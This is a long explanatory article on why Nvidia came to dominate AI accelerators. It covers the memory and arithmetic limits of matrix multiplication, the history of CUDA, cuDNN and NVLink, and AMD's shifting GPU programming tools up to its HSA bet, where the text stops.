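# Why AMD and Intel fell behind Nvidia in AI chips, and what it takes to challenge a dominant platform

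## AI accelerators and the companies that supply them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than a general-purpose processor. Some makers design these chips from scratch, while others adapt the graphics processing unit (GPU), which they first built to draw images for video games. Companies that develop AI models use accelerators in the hundreds of thousands for training (fitting a model to data) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests).

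Nvidia, a Californian company that began with graphics chips, supplies most AI accelerators.

AMD and Intel, both older than Nvidia, might have taken the lead in AI chips instead. AMD was already selling competing GPUs when researchers found that such chips suited neural networks, and Intel, then the world's largest chipmaker, had far more money to spend. Both fell behind, partly because customers choose a whole platform, meaning a family of chips together with the software, networking and developer skills that make it usable.

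### What one matrix multiplication requires

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, arranged in large tables called matrices. To process a token (a word or a piece of one), the network turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Suppose the list has 8,192 numbers and the matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, a realistic size for a model with 70 billion weights. To get one number of the result, the chip multiplies each number in the list by the matching weight in one row and adds up the products. Doing this for all the rows takes about 67 million multiplications and as many additions.

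No row depends on another row's result, so an accelerator devotes much of its chip area to thousands of simple units that multiply and add in parallel. A general-purpose processor has at most a few hundred cores, each good at running varied instructions one after another.

But the weights have to reach those units first. Suppose an accelerator, roughly in the class of Nvidia's H100 of 2022, does 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 3 trillion bytes a second from memory. At two bytes per weight, the matrix takes up 134 million bytes. Reading it takes about 45 microseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.13 microseconds, so the expensive part of the chip is idle more than 99% of the time.

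With 1,000 tokens at once the picture reverses. The arithmetic now takes about 134 microseconds, but the chip still reads the weights only once, and even with the inputs and outputs included the memory traffic takes only about 56. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for this trade-off, the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

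Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (bytes read per second), and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte it moves. Memory bandwidth limits the task's speed whenever I is below P/B, which is about 333 for the imaginary chip. Processing the single token takes about 1 operation per byte, and processing the thousand tokens takes about 800.

Both situations arise every time a model answers a request. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill, where arithmetic is the limit. It then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode, where memory is the limit. A provider can serve many users together so that the chip uses each weight it reads for several requests, but this helps only up to a point because each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which the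 chip must read again for each new token. The weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes, and Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for one conversation of 128,000 tokens would add 43 gigabytes. Training is more like prefill, since the chips process many tokens at once.

Moving data also uses energy. Fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes only a few, according to figures Patel and Singh cite for an older manufacturing process. Accelerator makers therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed beside the processor. The size and speed of this memory often limit how fast a model runs. Patel and Singh conclude that memory, not arithmetic, is the decisive constraint on large language models. That seems right for decode, but by their own analysis it is too strong for prefill, and probably for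 much of training.

Performance also depends on the network between chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, so those 140 gigabytes of weights do not fit on one. An operator has to split the matrices between chips. Each chip computes its share of the rows, and the chips must exchange results before they can start on the next matrix. A slow link leaves them idle, just as slow memory does. Rack-scale systems address this by putting dozens of accelerators in one cabinet, with a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 holds 72. Networking made up about $20 billion of the $131.4 billion of data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the nine months to October 2025.

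### The software between model and chip

Researchers write models in a framework, such as PyTorch or Google's JAX, where a matrix multiplication involving 67 million individual multiplications takes one short line of code. The framework passes the operation to a library, a collection of ready-made routines that usually comes from the chip's maker. The library selects a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator. It may hold many kernels for matrix multiplication alone, because the best way to cut a matrix into blocks depends on its size, the number format and the exact chip. A compiler translates the kernel from code a programmer can read into the chip's own instructions. Finally, the operating system uses a driver to control the chip, load the instructions and start the work.

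The quality of this lower-level software greatly affects speed. In the single-token example, a kernel that reads the matrix twice instead of once takes twice as long, whatever the chip's advertised speed. On Nvidia's chips, the libraries, kernels and compiler are part of CUDA, the proprietary programming system the company launched in the 2000s. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, most of which is open source.

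A model written entirely in PyTorch may run on another maker's chip with few changes, but if a model relies on hand-written CUDA kernels, an engineer must first rewrite them and make them fast again. That work adds to the customer's switching cost, which is the money, time and risk involved in moving to another platform. A platform has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as others join. For example, when a developer publishes a CUDA kernel, every other owner of Nvidia chips can use it.

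Moving a model to a different chip carries some risk even when the code runs at the first attempt. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. These differences can build up over many layers. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found accuracy varying by up to 9%, partly because of the inference hardware. A careful customer therefore has to test a model again after moving it.

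### Merchant chips and in-house chips

Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which anyone may buy. Google and Amazon design in-house chips, mainly for their own data centres. Google's is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon's main one is Trainium. The TPU is only partly in-house. According to Epoch AI, Google designs its overall architecture, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and sells them to Google.

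Companies design their own chips largely to avoid paying the merchant's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after the cost of making the product. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, which went on sale in late 2024, costs about $6,400 to make, and Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A company that needs enough chips can pay for its own design and keep some of that difference, though Broadcom also takes a margin and the engineers are expensive.

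Large buyers compare accelerators by total cost of ownership, which is the price of the hardware plus the cost of power, buildings, networking and upkeep over its life. An accelerator with a lower purchase price can cost more overall if it needs more cabinets and electricity to do the same work.

The line between the two kinds of chip has become less clear, because Google, which first made TPUs for its own use, now competes with Nvidia for outside customers. In October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs.

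### Three measures of the market

Nvidia's data-centre revenue is nearly thirteen times AMD's. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, out of total revenue of $115.8 billion. AMD's data-centre sales were $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). The gap in accelerators is probably wider, because AMD's figure includes its large EPYC server processor business, though Nvidia's also includes networking and some ordinary processors.

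Broadcom, a contractor to companies that want their own chips, has more AI revenue than AMD and appears to be second only to Nvidia. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, the company forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its fourth quarter, which covers nearly the same months as Nvidia's quarter. That total includes networking chips as well as TPUs and custom accelerators for OpenAI and Meta.

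Revenue is a flawed measure because it weights each chip by its price, and Nvidia's prices include a very large margin. A chip bought at Nvidia's price counts for much more than an equally fast one obtained at closer to cost.

Epoch AI avoids this by counting computing power in H100-equivalents, which express an accelerator's peak arithmetic speed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. By this count, Epoch AI found that Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its own TPUs, which a comparison of Nvidia's and AMD's sales leaves out.

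These counts are estimates, with room for error. For each generation of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI divides reported revenue by estimated prices. The results can be checked against Huang's disclosure that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million H100-class chips and 2.54 million Blackwells, close on the first and about 15% low on the second. Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else. The longer record inflates Nvidia's total relative to the others, but only slightly, because recent shipments are much larger than older ones.

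The unit is a crude measure because it uses each chip's highest speed on 8-bit numbers and ignores memory and networking, which often decide how fast a model runs. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold over a year in which peak computing power rose only 2.6-fold.

TPUs have probably gained market share since the end of 2025. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or around 26% a quarter. One quarter is weak evidence of a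 trend, but a doubling is well above that rate.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anyone selling a new AI chip therefore faces a few very large buyers, several of which design accelerators themselves.

The third measure is use in research. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that AI papers name. Based on counts up to 1 June, it projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, of which 44,715, or about 91%, are of Nvidia chips. AMD's mentions are projected to nearly double, from 251 to 472, but that is still less than 1% of the total. Apple, whose laptops many developers use to run small models, has 998.

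Mentions of TPUs in papers fall by 7%, even though Google is installing TPUs in very large numbers. Papers come disproportionately from universities and open laboratories. The companies with the most computing power publish less of their best work, and many authors who rent a model through a cloud service never learn which chip ran it. Paper counts are therefore a poor guide to who buys accelerators, but they are better evidence of which chips researchers know how to program, and so of where the network effect is strongest.

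Model pages show a similar pattern, but with more missing data. Ríos and colleagues examined 3,876 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found signs of Nvidia training hardware for 1,581. At least 40% gave no sign of any chip, so Nvidia appears in about two thirds or more of the rest. That share may be a little high because the classifier treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence, and a developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run a model.

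Suppliers' shares of contracts for future capacity are quite different from their shares in the papers. By Air Street Press's count in mid-2026, OpenAI had signed for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity: 10 with Nvidia, 10 with Broadcom for OpenAI's own chip, and 6 with AMD. Most of that capacity did not yet exist.

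## How Nvidia built CUDA, 2004 to 2020

CUDA began as a way for scientists to run their own calculations on graphics chips. In the early 2000s, these chips were much faster at arithmetic than ordinary processors, but they accepted only graphics work. Nvidia's GeForce 6 could do 108 billion operations a second, compared with 8 billion for a general-purpose processor of the time, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021), a history by two Nvidia researchers and the company's former chief scientist. To use that speed, a physicist had to store the data as an image, describe the calculation as the shading of a triangle, and read the answer from the finished picture.

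### From Brook to the GeForce 8800

Ian Buck, then a doctoral student at Stanford, helped write a language that hid all this. The language, Brook, extended the programming language C so that a programmer could give the GPU a long list of data and a function to apply to every item (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004, *Brook for GPUs*). Brook's compiler translated this into graphics operations. On five test programs, including ray tracing and image segmentation, Brook was about as fast as hand-written GPU code and up to seven times faster than an ordinary processor.

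Buck joined Nvidia in 2004. Bill Dally, who led Stanford's research on this style of computing, had been advising the company's chip designers since 2003, so Nvidia could develop its next chip and a language for it together. (AMD later adopted Brook for its own GPUs.)

The chip, the GeForce 8800, went on sale in November 2006. Earlier GPUs used one kind of circuit to process the corners of triangles and another to process pixels. The 8800 used a single kind, the streaming multiprocessor, for both jobs, and it could also run programs that had nothing to do with graphics. Each multiprocessor had a small shared memory that let a program's threads, which run in parallel, exchange intermediate results without using the card's slower main memory. The cards cost $599 and $449, and Nvidia aimed them first at "hardcore gamers", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips*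 (2006).

Nvidia announced CUDA in the same week, with a compiler that let programmers write for the chip in C. Nvidia (2006) intended it for product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics. Nvidia (2007) also mentioned seismic surveys for oil and gas, bioscience and financial modelling when it released a public test version in February 2007.

### CUDA on every gaming card

Nvidia put CUDA on its GeForce gaming cards, rather than only on expensive professional cards, whether or not the buyer had any use for it. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, explained in a 2026 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, that "install base defines an architecture." Developers want to write for machines that many people own, and Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce cards a year. Many researchers and students played games or built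 their own computers from the same parts.

Huang remembers the decision as close to an existential threat. He says that CUDA raised the cost of the GPU by 50% when Nvidia's gross margin was 35%, that gamers would not pay extra for it, and that the company's market value fell from between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion.

Nvidia's accounts support only part of that. These figures come from its *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US stock-market regulator. Its financial years end in late January, so fiscal 2008 is roughly calendar year 2007.

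| | Fiscal 2008 | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.10 billion | $3.42 billion | $3.33 billion |
| Gross margin | 45.6% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Research and development | $692 million | $856 million | $909 million |
| Net profit or loss | $798 million | −$30 million | −$68 million |

If a card sells for $100 at a 35% margin, it costs $65 to make. A 50% rise in that cost, to $97.50, would cut the margin to 2.5%. Nvidia's overall margin never fell anywhere near that low in a full year. In fiscal 2008, the first full year after the GeForce 8800 went on sale, it rose 3.2 percentage points to a company record, Nvidia reported at the time.

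The margin fell 11 points a year later, but Nvidia attributed the drop to causes other than CUDA. It set aside $196 million to repair and replace faulty notebook chips, which accounts for about 6 of the points. Write-downs of unsold stock rose by about $50 million, which accounts for roughly another point and a half, and competition pushed prices down. Nvidia's share of the market for separate notebook GPUs fell from 75% to 63%, according to its annual report for fiscal 2009. By the last quarter of fiscal 2010, the margin had recovered to 44.7% while the cards still carried CUDA, and Nvidia did not attribute the recovery to any change in CUDA (Nvidia, 2010).

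A faulty batch of notebook chips and a recession explain most of the fall in Nvidia's margin, but Huang's version has some basis. In fiscal 2009 Nvidia launched CUDA cards across a wide range of prices, and the cost of extra circuitry is a larger share of a cheap card's price. Nvidia did not publish CUDA's cost separately, so what the margin would have been without it cannot be calculated from its accounts.

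Nvidia's share price also fell, from a high of $27.59 to a low of $5.75 within fiscal 2009. With about 548 million shares, its market value dropped from $15 billion to $3.2 billion, so even the low point was about twice the value Huang remembers. Over the same fiscal year, an index of semiconductor shares lost 40% and Nvidia lost 69%.

Research spending is better evidence of a sacrifice. It rose from 17% of revenue to 27% in two years as sales fell, although a one-off charge for employees' share options made up $90 million of the final year's figure. Staff took pay cuts, and Huang said in Nvidia's April 2010 letter to shareholders that these had allowed the company to avoid layoffs.

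Some of the money went into teaching, because scientists who had spent their careers writing programs that did one thing at a time could make little use of a parallel chip. David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois developed a graduate course whose lecture notes became a standard textbook. Nvidia also funded "CUDA Centers of Excellence" at universities. According to Nvidia's *2009 Press Releases* (2009), the one at the University of Tennessee was developing linear algebra libraries for the chips, so outsiders were already adding to the platform. On its results call in early 2009, Nvidia said there were well over 25,000 CUDA developers, according to StatementDog's transcript. By April 2010 it counted 60,000, and more than 300 universities taught CUDA.

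### How deep learning arrived

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was a small field in the 2000s. Its main algorithms dated from the 1980s or earlier, but training a large network took too long to be practical.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford trained deep belief networks on a gaming card, the Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, which had 240 cores and 1 gigabyte of memory. Deep belief networks are an early kind of network that learns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Copying data between the computer and the card is slow, so the researchers kept the network's weights on the card throughout and sent the training examples over in large batches. Training ran up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor (a different version of the abstract gives 55). A four-layer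 network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

Two processor cores are a weak baseline, and a server with more of them would have narrowed the gap, but two were what a researcher was likely to have on the desk. The alternative was a data centre. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes training a network with a billion connections on 10 million images, which took three days on 16,000 processor cores across 1,000 machines. Very few organisations besides Google could do that.

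Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto persuaded the field with their entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), describes a network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled images. They used two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. The network did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half on each card and had the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days according to the paper, though Dally and colleagues put it at two weeks. The correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had abandoned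 their hand-designed methods.

Krizhevsky had written the CUDA kernels for convolution, the network's main operation, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. He did this as a graduate student using a shop-bought card, which is good evidence for Huang's argument about installed base. The following year, a team that again included Ng trained a billion-weight network with far less equipment than the earlier one had used. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2013) reports that training took a couple of days on three GPU servers, and that the team scaled up to 11 billion weights on 16 servers.

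Each research group was still writing and maintaining its own kernels. Nvidia took over that job in 2014 with cuDNN, a library of standard neural network operations. Sharan Chetlur, Cliff Woolley and colleagues describe it in *cuDNN: Efficient Primitives for Deep Learning* (2014). A common way to speed up convolution was to copy overlapping patches of the image into a large temporary matrix and multiply it, which used a lot of memory. cuDNN instead builds each piece of the matrix in on-chip memory only when the calculation needs it. Adding cuDNN to Caffe, a popular framework, made a standard model run 36% faster and use less memory.

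A gain of 36% is small next to the 55- or 70-fold speed-up of 2009, and the labour saved was probably the more important benefit. Chetlur and colleagues point out that kernels must be optimised again whenever the chips change. With cuDNN, Nvidia's engineers did that work once for everybody, and researchers who used Caffe did not have to know any CUDA.

### Why a fast kernel suits only one chip

The textbook program for matrix multiplication is three short loops, and it gives the right answer on any chip. Making it fast is much harder. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens and a matrix of 8,192 rows and columns, the imaginary chip needs 134 microseconds for the arithmetic.

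The programmer's main concern is how much data the kernel moves from memory. The kernel calculates about 8.2 million results, each from 8,192 input numbers and 8,192 weights. If it fetched these from main memory separately for each result, it would move 268 gigabytes, which would take about 90 milliseconds, more than 600 times as long as the arithmetic.

So the programmer divides the results into tiles. Suppose each multiprocessor works on a tile of 128 by 128 results. It loads a slice of the inputs and a slice of the weights into its shared memory, uses each number 128 times, and then loads the next slices. Total traffic falls 128-fold to 2.1 gigabytes. Moving that much data still takes 0.7 milliseconds, five times as long as the arithmetic, so the programmer must also choose the order of the tiles. Neighbouring tiles need many of the same numbers. If they run at about the same time, a cache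 that all the multiprocessors share can supply the repeated numbers. In this example, the cache has to supply about four fifths of the data for memory traffic to take no longer than the arithmetic.

Larger tiles would cut the traffic further, but they take up more space on the chip. With two-byte numbers and slices 64 deep, one pair of slices occupies 32 kilobytes. Main memory is slow to respond, so a good kernel requests the next slices well before it needs them. Keeping four pairs on the chip at once takes 128 kilobytes. Each multiprocessor on Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has up to 164 kilobytes of shared memory, compared with up to 96 on its predecessor, the V100. This kernel therefore runs on the A100 but will not start on the V100. With only two pairs it would run on both, but the A100 would probably spend more time waiting for data.

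The number format also matters. Formats with fewer bits take less memory and the chip multiplies them faster, but they are less accurate, so a kernel often multiplies in 16 bits and keeps the running totals in 32. Since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre chips have had tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. On the V100 that instruction works on 4-by-4 matrices. An A100 tensor core multiplies an 8-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-8 one in every cycle and supports several more formats. The programmer has to lay out the numbers in the pattern the instruction requires, which varies by chip.

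The tiles must also be divided among the multiprocessors, which is called scheduling. Tiles of 256 by 128 would divide this job into 256 pieces. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, so if each handles one tile at a time, two rounds finish the work with 97% of the chip busy. An A100 has 108, so it needs a third round in which only 40 are busy, and about a fifth of the chip's capacity is wasted over the whole job.

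These choices affect each other. A bigger tile leaves less room for slices, and a smaller number format leaves more. So engineers usually write many versions of a kernel and time them. A kernel for another maker's chip needs the same search, often from a worse starting point. AMD's data-centre GPUs, for instance, run threads in groups of 64 where Nvidia's use 32, and their matrix instructions have different shapes.

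Nvidia also faces this work with every new generation of chips, and it publishes a collection of templates, CUTLASS, to speed it up. Dally and colleagues report that in one round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, better software made Nvidia's training up to 2.1 times faster on the same hardware. This best case gives a rough idea of how much speed a new chip can lose while its software is immature.

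### What builds up around the first platform

The need for new kernels protects Nvidia even though its own chips also require them every two years or so. One reason is that old CUDA programs generally run on new Nvidia chips straight away, though perhaps not at full speed, so customers can start work while they wait for the improved libraries. On another maker's chip, the same program does not run until somebody translates it.

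The number of chips that share the cost also matters. If tuning a set of kernels takes $1 million of engineers' time, that is $1 per chip for a company that sells a million chips and $100 per chip for one that sells 10,000. The smaller company has to either spend more per chip to offer the same speed or offer less speed.

The rest of the platform grows in the same way. A profiler shows a programmer whether a kernel is waiting for memory or for arithmetic, and a debugger helps find the one thread among thousands that went wrong. Both improve as users report faults. If enough people use the platform, someone who gets an obscure error message can usually find a forum post about it. Employers can hire engineers who learned CUDA at university, and students learn it because employers ask for it. By 2021 over 600 scientific applications ran on GPUs, by Dally and colleagues' count, along with all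 the main deep-learning frameworks. In a 2025 letter, Nvidia's chief executive listed separate libraries for gene sequencing, weather, chip manufacturing and a dozen other fields.

cuDNN had a side effect that works against Nvidia, though. It let more researchers work entirely within a framework, and a competitor can serve them by supplying a library with the same functions. The protection is strongest where people invent new operations, because no library has those yet. Those people tend to be at the front of the field, and everyone else copies their code.

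### From chip to system

After 2012 Nvidia began to design its hardware around neural networks. The largest step was adding tensor cores, which carry out matrix instructions. An instruction on Nvidia's 2012 chips did at most two operations per thread, so much of the chip's work was fetching instructions and data. The V100's matrix instruction does 128. With it, the V100 reached 125 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 21 trillion for the previous generation.

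Dally and colleagues calculate that the inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose 317-fold between 2012 and 2020, mainly because of such instructions and smaller number formats. The comparison favors the 2020 GPU because it compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 8-bit arithmetic in 2020, and the 2020 figure applies only to matrices in which half the weights are zero.

As models outgrew single GPUs, the connections between them became important. When several GPUs train one model, each typically works on its own share of the examples and calculates how it would adjust every weight. The GPUs then have to add up all their adjustments so that their copies of the model stay identical. Nvidia's library for this and similar exchanges is NCCL, the Nvidia Collective Communications Library, which dates from the mid-2010s. One of its methods arranges the GPUs in a ring. Each passes part of its adjustments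 to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes on the sum, and once the totals are complete they travel round the ring again. With N GPUs and S bytes of adjustments, each GPU sends

2 × S × (N − 1) / N

bytes, which stays below 2S however many GPUs take part.

For a model with a billion weights at two bytes each, trained on eight GPUs, the exchange comes to 3.5 gigabytes per GPU at every training step. It takes around 110 milliseconds over the standard connection inside a 2020 server, which carries about 32 gigabytes a second. NVLink, the direct link between GPUs that Nvidia introduced with its Pascal generation, cuts that to about 12 milliseconds on an A100. NCCL has to detect which links connect which GPUs and choose routes accordingly, so it depends on the hardware much as a matrix kernel does.

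At that time, NVLink connected the GPUs within one server. To connect servers to each other, large clusters used InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers. Coates and colleagues had used it for their GPU servers in 2013. The main supplier of InfiniBand was Mellanox, an Israeli company. Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox for $6.9 billion in March 2019 and completed the purchase in April 2020, after China's regulator approved it.

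After buying Mellanox, Nvidia could sell a whole cluster. Its own Selene machine used InfiniBand to connect 560 servers with eight A100s each, for a total of 4,480 GPUs. In nine months of 2025, Nvidia sold $20 billion of networking equipment, almost three times what it had paid for Mellanox, though the sales figure also includes NVLink. Competitors could still connect their chips with InfiniBand or Ethernet, but they now had to match Nvidia's network and its software as well as its chips, or find partners who could.

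### Foresight and luck

Nvidia did not foresee deep learning when it built CUDA. None of the uses listed in its 2006 announcement was a neural network. In his April 2010 letter to shareholders, Huang called CUDA one of the most important things the company had ever created, and his examples were a tsunami researcher in Japan and a quantum physicist in Taiwan. He came closest to deep learning when he mentioned computer vision and surveillance systems that could pick out a person in an airport, a job that neural networks later took over.

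A year later Huang was focused on phones. In Nvidia's *2011 Annual Review, Notice of Annual Meeting, Proxy Statement and Form 10-K* (2011), he called energy-efficient processors the company's "latest reinvention" and estimated that phones would open up a market of about $30 billion. CUDA came near the end of the letter, under scientific discovery. The letter also presented the GTX 580 as a card for gamers, about eighteen months before AlexNet, trained on two of them, won its contest. Nvidia was therefore making at least two big bets at once, and Huang gave phones more prominence than CUDA. Revenue from Tegra, the mobile chip, then more than quadrupled to $360 million, according to Nvidia's *2012 Annual Report* (2012), but the phone bet eventually failed and Nvidia largely withdrew from that market.

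Nvidia also received a windfall from Intel. In January 2011, Intel agreed to pay it $1.5 billion over six years for patent licences, in a deal that settled a legal dispute over chipsets. That averaged $250 million a year, about as much as Nvidia's net profit for fiscal 2011.

Researchers outside Nvidia ran the decisive experiments. Nvidia's own history of the period, *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, credits the breakthrough to Hinton, Ng and Yann LeCun, and describes the company as working on GPU computing in general.

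There is evidence that Nvidia foresaw a broader demand for parallel computing. It hired Buck in 2004, when GPU computing had hardly any customers, and kept paying for CUDA through two years of losses. Huang's reasoning about installed base required only that some important calculation would turn out to be highly parallel, and that whoever needed it would already have a programmable card. It was a good bet, but Nvidia could not know when it would pay off. Huang has said that it took a decade.

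Nvidia's response after 2012 depended less on luck. It released cuDNN within two years of AlexNet and tensor cores within five, and it agreed to buy Mellanox within seven, all years before ChatGPT made demand for AI chips obvious. AMD was selling gaming cards with comparable arithmetic speed in 2012, so it could have benefited from much of the same luck.

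## Why AMD missed the start of deep learning, 2006 to 2022

AMD entered the GPU business on 25 October 2006, when it completed its purchase of ATI, a Canadian maker of graphics chips. Nvidia launched the GeForce 8800 two weeks later. ATI was then arguably ahead in using graphics chips for general computing. Folding@home, a Stanford project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had just begun using ATI's Radeon X1900 and reported speeds 20 to 40 times those of an ordinary processor.

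For years, AMD's cards had specifications competitive with Nvidia's. Its FireStream 9370 of 2010 had a peak speed of 2.6 trillion operations a second, compared with about 1.6 trillion for the GTX 580, the Nvidia card used to train AlexNet. AMD also had programming tools at about the same time as Nvidia, but it changed them repeatedly over the next ten years, and few researchers trained neural networks with any of them.

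### Close to Metal and the Stream kit

AMD (2006) announced Close to Metal, or CTM, on 14 November 2006, about a week after Nvidia announced CUDA. CTM gave programmers direct access to the GPU's native instructions and memory. AMD said this was up to eight times as fast as going through graphics software. But CTM came without a programming language, so developers had to write in the GPU's native instructions and track where each piece of data sat in memory, or use a tool from a start-up such as PeakStream, which Google bought in June 2007. A physicist who knew C could start work with CUDA in February 2007 but could do very little with CTM.

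Code written in one chip's instructions is also useless on the next chip if the design changes, as it did with AMD's Radeon HD 2900 in 2007. AMD's Justin Hensley conceded in his 2007 slides, *Close to the Metal*, that the first version was "tied too close to hardware". AMD replaced it with a layer that managed memory for the programmer and worked across several of its chips. In December 2007 it released the Stream kit, which added a version of Brook, Ian Buck's language from Stanford. AMD's customers got a C-like language about ten months after Nvidia's did.

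AMD was already working on matrix multiplication, the kind of calculation deep learning would need. Hensley reported that the HD 2900 multiplied matrices at 150 billion operations a second, or 64 billion including the time to copy data to and from the card. One of his two example applications was face recognition.

AMD's first computing card, the Stream Processor of 2006, used the same chip as the Radeon X1900 gaming card but cost $2,600, more than five times as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD launches "stream processor" accelerator board*. Marty Seyer, a senior vice president, said in AMD's announcement that scientific computing had "specific hardware demands not met by standard, off-the-shelf graphics products". At Nvidia, Huang was betting that ordinary GeForce gaming cards could be used for computing too.

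The price soon fell. The FireStream 9250 of June 2008 cost under $1,000 and reached a trillion operations a second, and the Stream kit also ran on Radeon gaming cards. But by early 2009 many developers were using CUDA, and AMD was about to ask its own smaller group to learn something else.

### What OpenCL left to each chipmaker

OpenCL is an open standard for programming GPUs and other parallel chips. Apple proposed it, and the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published the first version in December 2008. AMD adopted it in place of Brook because developers who did not want to depend on Nvidia could write one program for every maker's chips, and AMD would not have to attract them to a language of its own.

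An OpenCL kernel sits in a separate file, written in a dialect of C. When the main program runs, it checks which chips are present and passes the kernel to the chosen chip's driver, which compiles it. The standard defines what each operation in the kernel means, so a correct program should give nearly the same answer on any chip that supports it. Each chipmaker supplies its own compiler, driver, debugger and profiler, and decides when to support a new version of the standard. OpenCL includes no library for matrix multiplication or convolution, so somebody had to write those routines for each kind of chip.

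The standard did not hide the differences between chips that affected speed. Each processing unit in the HD 2900 could start five operations at once, but only if the compiler found five that did not depend on each other. A kernel that adds a long list of numbers to one running total must finish each addition before starting the next, so it fills one slot in five and runs at no more than a fifth of the chip's peak speed. Nvidia's chips ran one operation at a time for each thread and relied on having many threads, so the same kernel could run well on them. A programmer could keep five separate totals in each thread to suit AMD's chips, but the extra totals take up space that an Nvidia chip might use to run more threads. AMD sold chips of this general kind until it changed the design in 2012.

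Memory caused similar trouble. Fast matrix kernels keep their tiles in shared memory. On AMD's 2008 Radeon HD 4000 cards, shared memory was too restricted to meet the OpenCL standard, so AMD's software kept the tiles in the card's main memory. The kernels still gave the right answer but lost the benefit of tiling. Developers who cared about speed ended up with a different version of each kernel for each maker, which removed most of the reason for choosing OpenCL.

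The standard also depended on Nvidia's cooperation, and Nvidia had the least to gain from it. Smith (2015), in *AMD @ SC15*, wrote that Nvidia still supported only OpenCL 1.2 and seemed in no hurry to go further. CUDA had supported C++ from early on, while OpenCL kernels long had to be written in something close to plain C. AMD's own support was also weak in places. Most data centre servers have no monitor attached, and until about 2014, running OpenCL on such a server under Linux was "a bit of a hack", according to Smith.

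In *Boltzmann Initiative and Cycles?* (2015), a mailing-list thread about the Blender rendering software, one contributor complained that fragmentation was not improving and that Nvidia did not support OpenCL properly. That same month, Google released its TensorFlow framework, which could use GPUs only through CUDA.

### A bet on combined chips

AMD had bought ATI partly to put a processor and a GPU on one chip. In June 2012 it founded the HSA Foundation with ARM, Qualcomm, Samsung and others to promote the Heterogeneous System Architecture, a standard for such chips. On an HSA chip the processor and the GPU use the same memory addresses, so a program can tell the GPU where the data is instead of copying it. Hensley's matrix test, which lost more than half its speed to copying, shows why AMD wanted to avoid it.

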